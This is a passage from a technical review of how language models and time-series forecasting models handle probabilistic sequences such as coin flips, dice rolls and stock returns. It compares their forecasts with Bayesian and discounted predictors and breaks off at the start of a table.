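A different martingale property applies to every Bayesian, whether or not the Bayesian assumes that the source of the data can change. The average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present belief, so the present belief shouldn't predict the direction of the next update. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this property on beliefs about a fixed question, such as whether a statement is true. The score is the slope of a line fitted to changes in belief against initial beliefs, and for a Bayesian it is zero. A positive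 slope indicates entrenchment, which means that a model that initially leans towards an answer tends to lean further towards it.

### Drift in repeated answers, and its cost in bits

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found drift early in a continuation rather than late. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of this early shift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently.

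The two findings are compatible because the models in the coin tests had at least 20 observations before they generated anything, which put them past the stage at which Llama 3.1 drifted. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not guarantee it. They also reduced the early drift by fine-tuning models, without losing accuracy.

Chlon and colleagues argue that a violation of the martingale property matters only to the extent that it increases log loss, so the property should not be treated as a pass-or-fail test. They measured the forecasts of two Qwen2.5 models after 256 flips of a fixed coin, mixing in 1% of a uniform forecast to avoid extreme values. The excess loss relative to the exact Bayesian forecast was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible outcomes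 instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

An excess of 0.020 bits is small for one forecast, but if it continued for a thousand flips, it would total 20 bits, compared with at most 6 for the KT estimate. A forecaster with a discount factor of 0.95 has about the same excess per flip because it uses only about the last 20 flips. These measurements cover only the next item, so they don't conflict with larger errors in long continuations, where a model builds on its own output.

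### Random sequences that are too even

A model that generates coin flips samples each one from its own prediction, so its sequences are evidence of how it expects chance to behave. For *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI models to generate flips of a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each of 13 probabilities between 5% and 95%.

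The sequences from GPT-3.5 had roughly the right share of tails, but that share varied too little from one sequence to the next. For a real coin with a chance of tails near 50%, the share has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across sequences of 50 flips. The variation was smaller for GPT-3.5 and smaller still for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's sequences also contained too few long runs. When the prompt specified a chance of exactly 50%, the models mostly alternated between heads and tails, but they did not do this at 49% or 51%.

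Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce this behaviour with a simple rule:

P(tails) = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips,

where p is the requested chance and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. For a fair coin, four tails in the last five flips reduce the chance of another to 20%, and five reduce it to zero. This rule has a short memory, but it uses recent flips in the opposite way from a predictor that allows for change. After five tails, that predictor would suspect a coin biased towards tails and raise its forecast.

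The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether the source was random. Its answers strongly favoured a random source until the sequence reached a certain length, then quickly shifted to strongly favour a non-random one. The researchers take this sharp switch as a sign that the model picks a single hypothesis instead of averaging over several. But averaging can also produce a sharp switch. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern relative to a fair coin, so its probability rises from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips.

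Other models also produce sequences that are too even. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *How Random is Random?*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias they tested in coin sequences, often in exaggerated form, while GPT-3.5 was closer to random. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models further trained to suit human preferences tended to avoid repeats when generating ten whole numbers from 0 to 10, although 99.8% of truly random sequences of this kind contain a repeat. In an informal test of newer models, the forum user japancolorado told Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT models to flip a coin and then typed "again" (*japancolorado's shortform*). All of them gave heads first, a common bias in coin prompts, and then tails.

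Models may avoid runs more because they were asked for a random sequence than because they predict too few runs in real flips. A model given that request can draw on the many sequences in its training text that people made up. If models also avoided runs when continuing real flips, T₂ would be negative, but most passed that check on short continuations.

### The gambler's fallacy and the hot hand

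The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak of independent outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely, while the hot-hand fallacy is the belief that it makes another outcome of the same kind more likely. Only the hot-hand fallacy resembles an assumption that the source changes, because a source with good and bad spells produces more streaks than a fixed one.

Several sources don't clearly separate the hot-hand fallacy from the gambler's fallacy. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short scenarios about both. But the summary from its publisher, INFORMS, *AI Thinks Like Us*, reports that ChatGPT was prone to the "hot-hand (gambler's) fallacy", as if the two were the same. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that models playing slot machines described independent outcomes as hot or cold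 streaks. Its list of phrases for the gambler's fallacy includes both "hot streak" and a win that is "due", so a count based on the list can't show whether a model expects a streak to continue or end.

Larger models usually do well when the question is explicit. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on ten questions about beliefs, including one on the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. But these are classic psychology questions, and a model may know the textbook answer without applying it to a record of wins and losses.

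Bini and colleagues also showed models a graph of a series in which each value depended partly on the one before, and asked them for forecasts. The smaller models overestimated how long the effect of a shock would last, which is similar to a hot-hand belief. The larger models' estimates were about right.

In a forecasting experiment by Kremer and colleagues (2011), the best forecaster ignores recent surprises when daily demand only fluctuates around a fixed level, but adjusts by 94% of each surprise when the level is unstable. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats this experiment and a similar ordering task with language models. On average, the models' decisions were closer to the optimum than people's.

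Gambling tasks give some evidence of a hot-hand pattern in behaviour. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines with a middle-income persona and bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row, but about $25 after losses. With a poor persona, it kept its bets low and stable. The difference is only weak evidence of a belief in streaks, because a player who has just won also has more money to bet. Some machines also changed at random, so a streak on those could have been informative.

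Recent models may still infer patterns that aren't there, even when the order of the data doesn't matter. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao et al., 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with about 100 people per task. In one task, participants read about 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad actions by members of another. The proportion of good actions was the same in both, but most models chose a teammate from the first community significantly more than half the time, and on average they did so more often than people.

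Mai and colleagues count a consistent preference for the larger group as an illusion. But with a uniform prior, the chance of a good action is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one, so a Bayesian who had to choose would always pick the larger group. A separate task, in which models rated how strongly two ambiguous events were connected, doesn't have this problem.

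### Why people see change in chance

People sometimes see order in random sequences and sometimes miss it in ordered ones. Sequences that alternate about 60% of the time look the most random to them, whereas a fair coin alternates 50% of the time. In *auto-psych* (2026), AI agents searched for theories that explain such judgements. In some runs, the agents arrived at a theory that people compare a sequence's share of heads and rate of alternation with a mental prototype. In another, they arrived at a Bayesian theory, and the data hardly distinguished between the two.

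People also expect too many reversals when they make decisions outside the laboratory. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* describes a study of loan officers who were paid for every loan they approved. They were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. The effect was stronger after two approvals in a row and weaker when their pay depended more on accuracy.

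In other settings, people expect streaks to continue. ScienceBlog's *Why We Can't Stop Believing Past Luck Shapes What Comes Next* reports on experiments in which more than 12,000 people guessed coin tosses. Lucky guesses made them more optimistic about the next toss and unlucky ones more pessimistic, even when they knew the outcomes were random.

Yu and Cohen's *Sequential Effects* (2008) attributes people's sensitivity to streaks to a default belief that the world changes. In simple reaction tasks, people respond faster when a stimulus continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, even if the order is random. Someone who assumed a fixed chance of repetition would learn it and gradually stop reacting to such runs, but someone who assumes that this chance may change at any time keeps giving recent trials extra weight, however long the experiment lasts. This makes sense in a changing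 environment, but a coin's chance of repeating is fixed, so its recent tosses should get no extra weight.

The gambler's fallacy can lead people to believe that a stable process has changed. Someone who thinks that a fair coin alternates 60% of the time will put the chance of four more heads after a first head at 2.6%, when it is actually 6.3%. Underestimating the streak's probability by a factor of about 2.4 makes a change in the coin seem more plausible. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) analyses a similar effect in hiring. Managers who expect good and bad applicants to alternate too often are surprised by a run of weak ones. They may conclude that applicants for different jobs come from pools of different quality, even when there is only one pool.

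Language models could learn either error from text that people wrote. If so, a model could misread a streak without inferring anything about change from the data in its prompt.

### What extended reasoning changes

Many recent models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) tests whether this reasoning helps them combine random samples correctly. The test is a game with four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red and green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one.

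The same button is biased throughout a game, so the order of the results carries no information about which one it is. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cancels nearly three reds.

To describe how players depart from this rule, Guiomar and colleagues fit a memory parameter β. After each result, the player's stored evidence becomes

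new evidence = (1 − β) × old evidence + evidence from this result,

where evidence is measured as the logarithm of the odds. When β is positive, 1 − β is a discount factor and the player forgets. When β is negative, early evidence grows in importance and the player becomes stubborn. The table gives the odds for one button after three reds and a green, calculated from this rule.

| Memory parameter β | Green comes last | Green comes first |
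|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (forgetful) | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| 0 (correct) | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| −0.2 (stubborn) | 2.61 | 0.53 |

Guiomar and colleagues collected more than 55,000 games from language models and 4,600 from people. People named the right button in about 61% of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The best quarter of human players did about 7 percentage points better. Models that reasoned at length became more accurate in longer games, but the others hardly improved, so they were making little use of the evidence from the extra rounds.

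The best models had values of β close to zero, while poor ones often gave much more weight to new evidence than to old, or the reverse. In most models that could reason at different lengths, more reasoning moved β towards zero. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later favoured button A. With little reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b continued to favour C, but with more reasoning it switched to A. In this task, extended reasoning therefore brought the weights on old and new evidence closer to equal, which is correct when the source is fixed, rather than simply lengthening or shortening a model's memory.

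Reasoning also made final choices follow the accumulated evidence more closely and reduced arbitrary preferences for particular buttons. Some reasoning models drew conclusions from the samples they had as well as people did, or better. A later version of the study, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, reports that the internal activations of an open-weight reasoning model track the build-up of evidence that the fitted rule predicts.

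Extended reasoning helped much less with deciding which button to press next. Guiomar and colleagues measured how well each player made these choices by giving the player's samples to an ideal decision-maker and comparing its success with that of a near-optimal player that chose its own samples. By this measure, the best models did about as well as the lower three quarters of the human players, and the most skilled people did clearly better.

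## Language models on a coin or die whose bias changes

Giving recent flips extra weight wastes information from earlier flips while a coin's bias stays the same, but it helps once the bias changes. Two studies from 2025 gave language models sequences in which the source changed. Both used a fitted discount factor to measure forgetting and concluded that the models forget old observations, some of them within two or three flips. But fitting a discount factor to a model that never forgets a relevant flip could give a similar value.

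### Forecasts before the first flip

Gupta and colleagues took a model's forecast to be the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word, rescaled to sum to one. Their prompts were 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip. Most of the models came from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families and had about 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

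Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no earlier flips. This prior is poor for a coin but may be reasonable for text. Gupta and colleagues point out that some models need two tokens for "tails" and only one for "heads", which suggests that "tails" was rarer in the text used to build their vocabularies.

The researchers then added a sentence giving the share of flips that land heads. The sentence had little effect on base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and they gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated share. If the sentence gives 20% and the model forecasts 70%, its expected log loss is 0.77 bits per flip higher than if it had forecast 20%. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated share was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no substantial difference.

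Examples worked better than instructions. Three flips in the prompt improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Larger Pythia models were no better at using the examples, and the largest was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found one reason why examples outweigh a stated bias. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of 64 flips, a rise of 10 percentage points in their share of heads raised its forecast by 7.4 points. The same rise in a stated probability raised it by only 0.1 points. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips, the model's answer followed the stated probability and almost ignored the listed flips. The model could therefore use the stated bias to answer a question while barely using it to predict the next flip.

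*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the newer models Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.0 Pro still could not reliably sample from simple distributions described in the prompt. The paper tested sampling, so its results don't directly measure what these models would forecast for a coin.

### Fifty flips at 75%, then fifty at 25%

In the main test by Gupta and colleagues, a coin landed heads with probability 0.75 for 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. They compared each model's forecasts with those of a predictor that multiplies its old counts by a discount factor before adding each new flip. With a factor of 1, the predictor's forecasts had roughly the same shape as the models' forecasts but did not match them. They then found the factor that best fitted each model. The table adds the effective memory that each factor implies.

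| Model | Factor, base version | Effective memory in flips | Factor, instruction-tuned version | Effective memory in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but that fits only the three models with factors near 0.9. The other five have an effective memory of less than four flips. The instruction-tuned Gemma's factor gives the latest flip 69% of the weight, so a single tail after a long run of heads would lower the forecast for heads to 31%.

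They also write that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor, but mixed results from three pairs of models don't establish a general effect. The factor fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscalibrated priors, which can explain poor forecasts early in a sequence. But at a discount factor of 0.88, the starting counts keep less than 0.2% of their original weight after 50 flips, so later errors must depend mostly on how the model weights the flips. In Bayesian terms, that weighting reflects the model's prior about how the bias changes.

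### A die and a Gaussian mean

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on rolls of a six-sided die and on numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. At step 51 of 100, either the die's most frequent face changed or the Gaussian's mean dropped from 2 to −2. The best-fitting discount factor was below 1 in every case. They report that instruction tuning consistently lowered the factor, which conflicts with the result for Mistral in the coin study. Their abstract also mentions an agent task and prompting strategies that correct priors, but the paper gives no results for either.

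The discount factors in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the studies use different discounting rules. Zhang and colleagues raise the whole posterior to the power of the factor before each update. For a coin with a uniform prior, this shrinks the observed counts but leaves the prior unchanged. The rule in the coin study shrinks the prior too. After a long run of heads with a factor of 0.5, the first rule gives a 75% chance of another head, and the second gives almost 100%. The same forecasts from a language model could therefore yield different factors under the two rules.

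Zhang and colleagues also split the error into two parts. The updating error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model's forecast and that of the best-fitting discounted predictor. The model error is the divergence between that predictor's forecast and the true distribution. The updating error was typically less than 13% of the total, and they conclude that language models update proficiently while discounting old evidence.

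That percentage makes the language models look better than it should. The model error is bound to be large in these tasks, because no predictor could anticipate the change without advance knowledge. When the Gaussian mean drops, a predictor that still expects a mean of 2 has a divergence of about 11.5 bits at that step alone. The two parts also don't add up to the language model's actual error. A language model that tracked the true distribution perfectly would have an actual error of zero, but the split would still assign it an updating error and a model error, because the discounted predictor would lag behind the change. The percentage does show that the fitted predictor is much closer to the language models than to the truth, but Zhang and colleagues did not fit a predictor that detects changes, so it doesn't show that the language models are discounting.

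### Constant forgetting or a detected change?

A predictor that knows exactly when the coin changes could count every flip equally and start again with a uniform prior at the change. It would never discard a relevant flip. But a single discount factor fitted to its forecasts on the sequence with 50 flips at 75% and 50 at 25% would be just under 0.9, by a rough calculation that minimises the squared difference between the forecasts. Gupta and colleagues found similar factors, from 0.88 to 0.91, for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and the instruction-tuned Mistral.

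These three models may therefore forget constantly, or they may remember well and react when the evidence changes. The difference matters on a fixed coin, where only constant forgetting keeps adding to the loss. Correctly detecting changes can't easily explain factors as low as 0.3 to 0.7. But the fit uses a single number to describe every departure from ideal counting, so these factors may also reflect other errors, such as overreacting to each flip.

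The missing control is a sequence of the same length from a coin whose bias never changes. The researchers would give the model 100 flips at 75%, with the same prompt, and fit the factor again. The factor should stay the same if the model always forgets at the same rate, but rise towards 1 if the model reacts to evidence of change. The fit would depend on how the forecasts respond to chance runs of heads or tails. With a factor of 0.88, the forecasts would vary around 75% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 points after 100 flips for a predictor that weights all the flips equally.

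The existing data contain half of this control, since the coin's bias doesn't change during the first 50 flips. Researchers could fit a discount factor to those flips alone. They could also fit Adams and MacKay's change-point predictor to the full sequence. The comparison would be fair because, with a constant hazard rate, that predictor has one adjustable number, like the discounted predictor.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test. It gave seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average distance from the Bayesian forecast ranged from about 7 to 25 percentage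 points, depending on the coin.

These results show that language models can make large errors even when nothing changes, but not how quickly a model forgets. Samanta and colleagues did not fit a discount factor, and each request for a forecast included the total numbers of heads and tails so far, so a model could give old flips full weight without remembering any of them. The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. For Qwen 3B, it averaged 26 points with one flip per message and 15 with ten.

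An experiment with Gaussian draws gives better evidence against constant forgetting than the coin experiments do. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand draws from a Gaussian with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then switched the mean to 700. The model's forecast mean quickly moved close to 700, whereas a predictor that assumes a fixed source would need another thousand draws for its forecast mean to reach 500. The model's forecasts also became more spread out after the switch, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

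A discounted predictor would show the same wider spread, because it would briefly mix old and new numbers. Its spread would take longer to settle than its mean. When the old numbers have only 5% of the weight, the forecast mean is already 680, but the standard deviation is still 133.

The stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the mean alternated between 300 and 700 every thousand numbers. The language model adapted faster at later switches than at earlier ones. A predictor with a constant discount factor would take about the same time to respond at every switch, while one that learns the hazard rate, or learns that old regimes return, would speed up. Sarfati and colleagues call this early evidence, and it comes from one small model, but tests with repeated switches can distinguish constant discounting from learning how the regimes change.

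### Does attention explain the forgetting?

A transformer may discount old flips because it attends less to them. The two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether the amount of attention matters.

Gupta and colleagues generated many sequences of 100 flips in which the middle flips came from one coin and the outer flips from another. For each sequence, they measured the model's total attention to each group of flips and where its forecast fell in the exact Bayesian posterior. The correlations between attention and forecast position were 0.02 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero.

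At each step of the die task, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer attention to past rolls with its updating error. The correlation was −0.85, so the model tended to be closer to the fitted predictor when its attention to past rolls was higher. They conclude that attention governs the quality of updating, but the paper's introduction lists the opposite finding, that quality is "decoupled" from the size of the attention scores.

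The two measures differ in ways that could explain both results. The coin study compares different sequences of the same length and judges forecasts against a posterior that does not discount older flips. Its measure of where a forecast falls in that posterior is close to 0 when the forecast is too low and close to 1 when it is too high. A linear correlation with this measure can miss a link between attention and accuracy if some forecasts are too low and others too high. However, a second comparison, using the share of attention and the deviation from the posterior mean, also found no clear link. The die study compares successive steps, so both of its quantities can change just because the sequence is getting longer.

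A simple example shows how strong this effect of position could be. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens of instructions and one token per roll, and the model spreads its attention evenly over all of them. The share of attention on past rolls rises from 5% after one roll to 83% after a hundred. Suppose also that the updating error shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1) after t rolls, as the model's initial bias matters less. Over 100 steps, the correlation between the attention share and the updating error is about −0.83, although neither affects the other.

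Other evidence suggests that position matters. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) compared how three older language models used different positions in their input. The patterns were almost the same for different texts, with correlations above 0.99, and the bias toward recent positions was stronger in deeper layers. The die study measured attention only in the final layer.

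Zhang and colleagues could check for this effect by comparing the same step across many sequences, or by removing the part of each quantity that the step number predicts. The same concern applies to their finding that the model's internal activations fall into two clusters, one before the change and one after. The change came exactly halfway through the sequence. If the activations drifted steadily with position, an algorithm that must form two clusters would also tend to split them near the middle.

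An intervention gives clearer evidence than either correlation. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 64 flips, then prevented all positions after those flips from attending to the first 48. Only about a third of the sequence's influence on the forecast remained, even though the model had processed the last 16 flips with the earlier ones in view. The model therefore needs to attend to the old flips when it forecasts. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations in the coin study, because the model can need access to the flips even if the amount of attention it gives them doesn't predict accuracy.

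### Larger and newer models

Both studies from 2025 used small models released by 2024. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read a record of 64 flips with 25%, 50% or 75% heads, followed by 16 new flips of the same coin with 25% or 75% heads. Because they varied the two shares separately, the researchers could estimate how much the forecast depended on each. If a is the effect of the old share and S the effect of the new one, then the old record is worth

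w = 16 × a/S

new flips. For a predictor that assumes a fixed coin, w is 64. Dividing one effect by the other also cancels any general tendency to exaggerate or understate probabilities.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the 64 old flips were worth between 20 and 53 new ones, depending on the model and the question. Larger models did not consistently give the old flips more weight. Depending on the question, the old flips were worth 21 or 25 new ones for Llama-3.1-8B and 27 or 20 for the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B. If constant discounting were the only cause, a value of 20 would imply a discount factor of about 0.97, and 53 would imply about 0.995.

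These factors are much higher than those in the coin study. When the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B continued the sequence instead of answering a question, the old record carried as much weight as 17 new flips, which implies a factor of about 0.96 and an effective memory of about 26 flips. The coin study found a factor of 0.47 and a memory of about two flips for the same model.

Much of the difference may come from how the prompt presents the flips. Li and colleagues also wrote 100 flips as a sentence, as in the coin study, with different shares of heads in the two halves. They subtracted the effect of the first half on the forecast from that of the second, so equal weighting would give zero. The result was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.02 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for Gemma-3-12B, which indicates that the models gave recent flips much more weight. But in another format, where 16 new flips continued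 the same line as the old record, Llama's forecast did not respond to them. The same model can therefore give old flips too little or too much weight depending on the format, and a factor fitted in one format may not apply to another.

A value below 64 can also come from inferring that the bias changed, rather than from constant forgetting. With uniform priors on the biases, if the old record has 75% heads and the 16 new flips have 25%, the data are about 240 times as probable under a change between the two groups as under a fixed coin. A predictor that initially gave such a change a 1% chance would now give it about 70% and sharply reduce the weight of the old record. The experiment includes cases where the old and new shares are the same, but the reported values combine them with cases where the shares differ. The prompt describes the new flips as coming from the same coin, so a model that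 allows for a change gives that description less than full weight.

Reasoning brought the weights close to the right value. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave the 64 old flips as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the old flips a weight near 64, whether the prompt listed the flips or only gave their counts. GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list.

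Adding up all the heads and tails is right only if the coin's bias is fixed. At the end of the coin study's sequence, a model that added them all up would forecast about 50%, twice the true rate. To avoid this error, the model would have to compare earlier and later flips in its reasoning before combining them.

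## Forecasts of real series: trends, random walks and breaks

With coins, the researcher knows the source and can calculate the best forecast. Nobody knows the true source of a share price or a river's flow, so studies of real series compare models with simple rules instead. The most common rule is to repeat the last value, which is the best forecast for a random walk.

### Why a random walk looks like a trend

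Each step of a random walk permanently changes its level. Neighbouring values therefore share almost all their past steps, and the path looks smooth and directed even when the next step is equally likely to go up or down. In about 41% of long walks, the level spends at least 90% of the time on one side of its starting point. If we fit a straight line to each of many long walks, the lines account for 60% of the total squared variation around each walk's own average, although none of the walks has a trend.

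The last value is the best point forecast because future steps average zero whatever the past steps were. This rule is wasteful if the series returns to a mean. Suppose a series has variance V, and each deviation from the mean is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. The best forecast h steps ahead is

mean + φʰ × (last value − mean),

with an expected squared error of V(1 − φ²ʰ). Repeating the last value gives 2V(1 − φʰ). When φ is 0.9, that is only 5% worse than the best forecast one step ahead, but 78% worse twenty steps ahead. When φ is 0, the series is independent noise, and the last value has twice the squared error of the mean at every horizon.

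### One series, three forecasts

The table gives forecasts for the series 100, 102, 101, 103, 104, 103, 105, 107, 106, 109 under three assumptions. The rough 95% ranges exclude uncertainty in the estimated mean, slope and variances.

| Assumption | Next value | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise around a fixed mean | 104 ± 5.5 | 104 ± 5.5 |
| Random walk | 109 ± 3.5 | 109 ± 11 |
| Straight line plus independent noise | 108.8 ± 1.9 | 116.7 ± 1.9 |

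The random walk and the straight line give almost the same forecast for the next value, but their forecasts ten steps ahead differ by nearly 8. If the series instead had a break, where the level jumped just before the seventh value and has been steady since, the best forecast is the average of the last four values, 106.75.

The straight line accounts for 90% of the variation in the ten values. If the noise around it is independent, its slope is about eight standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence of a trend. But if the series is a random walk, the evidence for an upward drift has to come from the nine steps between the values. Their average is 1.0, about 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is only weak evidence.

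### GPT-4o and past stock returns

If a share price follows a random walk, its past returns (percentage changes in price) don't help predict the next one, and a forecaster should give them no weight. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, measured the weights that GPT-4o gives past returns. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. For each contest, GPT-4o received the stocks' last 12 weekly returns, without company names, and produced its own ranking.

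The researchers then estimated how the rankings and the actual returns depended on the return in each past week. The table shows the effect of a return one percentage point higher.

| Week of the return | People's ranking (places) | GPT-4o's ranking (places) | Actual return next week (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.13 | +0.39 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| One week earlier | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
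| Two weeks earlier | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

Both people and GPT-4o extrapolated recent returns. GPT-4o gave the latest week 13 times as much weight as the week before, while people gave it more than five times as much. A constant discount factor doesn't fit GPT-4o's weights well. The drop after the latest week implies a factor of about 0.08, which would make the weight on the third most recent week about a ninth of the measured value. GPT-4o also extrapolated when it saw price charts instead of numbers, though less strongly.

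Chen and colleagues call this extrapolation counterproductive because weekly stock returns tend to reverse. Their table only partly supports this. Returns from one and two weeks before the latest week did tend to reverse, but the latest week's return, which dominated GPT-4o's rankings, had no significant relation to the next week's. A further regression supports the claim better, because the part of the rankings that past returns explained was associated with lower returns afterwards.

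A ranking must give every stock a place, so a forecaster can't use one to say that past returns are uninformative. GPT-4o might have held that view and used the latest return only to break ties. However, it stated an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, which doesn't fit that view.

In a second test, GPT-4o read up to ten years of monthly returns for a single stock and gave an expected return and an 80% interval for the next month. Across about 10,000 cases, its intervals were 23.4 percentage points wide on average and contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. Intervals running from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same past returns were 25.5 points wide and contained the actual return 79.0% of the time. This percentile rule treats the months as exchangeable, and it came slightly closer to the 80% target than GPT-4o did. Chief financial officers did far worse in an earlier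 survey, where only 36% of actual returns fell inside their 80% intervals, though they were forecasting the whole market rather than a single stock.

GPT-4o's expected returns were too high. They averaged 2.2% a month, compared with 1.4% in the data it was given and about 1.1% in the month that followed. Fewer than 1% of its expected returns were negative.

Models from different developers show the same tendency to extrapolate. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the outlook for the S&P 500, the two models' answers had a correlation of 0.78, and both depended most on recent months. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test whether extended reasoning would change the answers.

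### How synthetic series give a forecasting model its prior

Other networks, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto, train specifically on time series. After training on many series, they forecast a new one from its history without retraining, which developers call zero-shot forecasting. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) counts 22 such models published at leading venues within a few years.

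*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), a Mistral AI report on a family of these models, treats the training series as a prior over the processes that could have produced a new series. The forecast is then approximate Bayesian inference, as in the prior-fitted networks for small tables. Part of this prior is artificial, since synthetic series made up 10% of the training data for the original Chronos, 20% for TimesFM, about a third for TiRex and 57.5% for Toto 2.0.

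Chronos's generator, KernelSynth, draws its series from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two times are related. As *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains, linear kernels produce trends, periodic kernels produce seasons, and a third type produces smooth local movement. KernelSynth picks several at random and combines them. *Reverso* (2026) describes a version that adds or multiplies one to five kernels and, half the time, also gives the series a straight-line trend that is equally likely to slope up or down. Its seasonal periods include 7, 12, 24, 52 and 365 steps, which suit daily, monthly, hourly and weekly data.

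A model trained on these series should therefore need less evidence to continue a line or a 24-step cycle than to continue a 23-step cycle. Its forecast also depends on how often each kind of series occurred in training. If it gives the random walk and the straight line equal posterior weight for the ten values above, its average forecast ten steps ahead is about 113. If it gives the line 80%, the forecast is about 115.

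Some generators leave out whole classes of behaviour. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes the generator behind ForecastPFN, an early model trained only on synthetic data. Each series is a trend multiplied by a seasonal pattern and a noise factor. A model trained only on such series would have to fit a random walk as some mixture of trend, season and noise.

The Timestral models first train on synthetic data alone, including series with regime changes and level shifts, and then on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The largest Timestral model has the lowest errors among the models compared on three standard benchmarks. Petralia and colleagues note that too much unpredictable variation in the training data makes forecasts needlessly wide for regular series, while too little makes the model overconfident.

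### Tests on noise, random walks, trends and jumps

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested three pretrained models on artificial series from 28 known processes. Each model read 208 values and forecast the next 48. The table gives each model's mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute error of a forecast that repeats the last value. The final column gives the score of a forecaster that knows the process, calculated from the definition of each process.

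| Series | Chronos-2 | Moirai | Toto | Process known |
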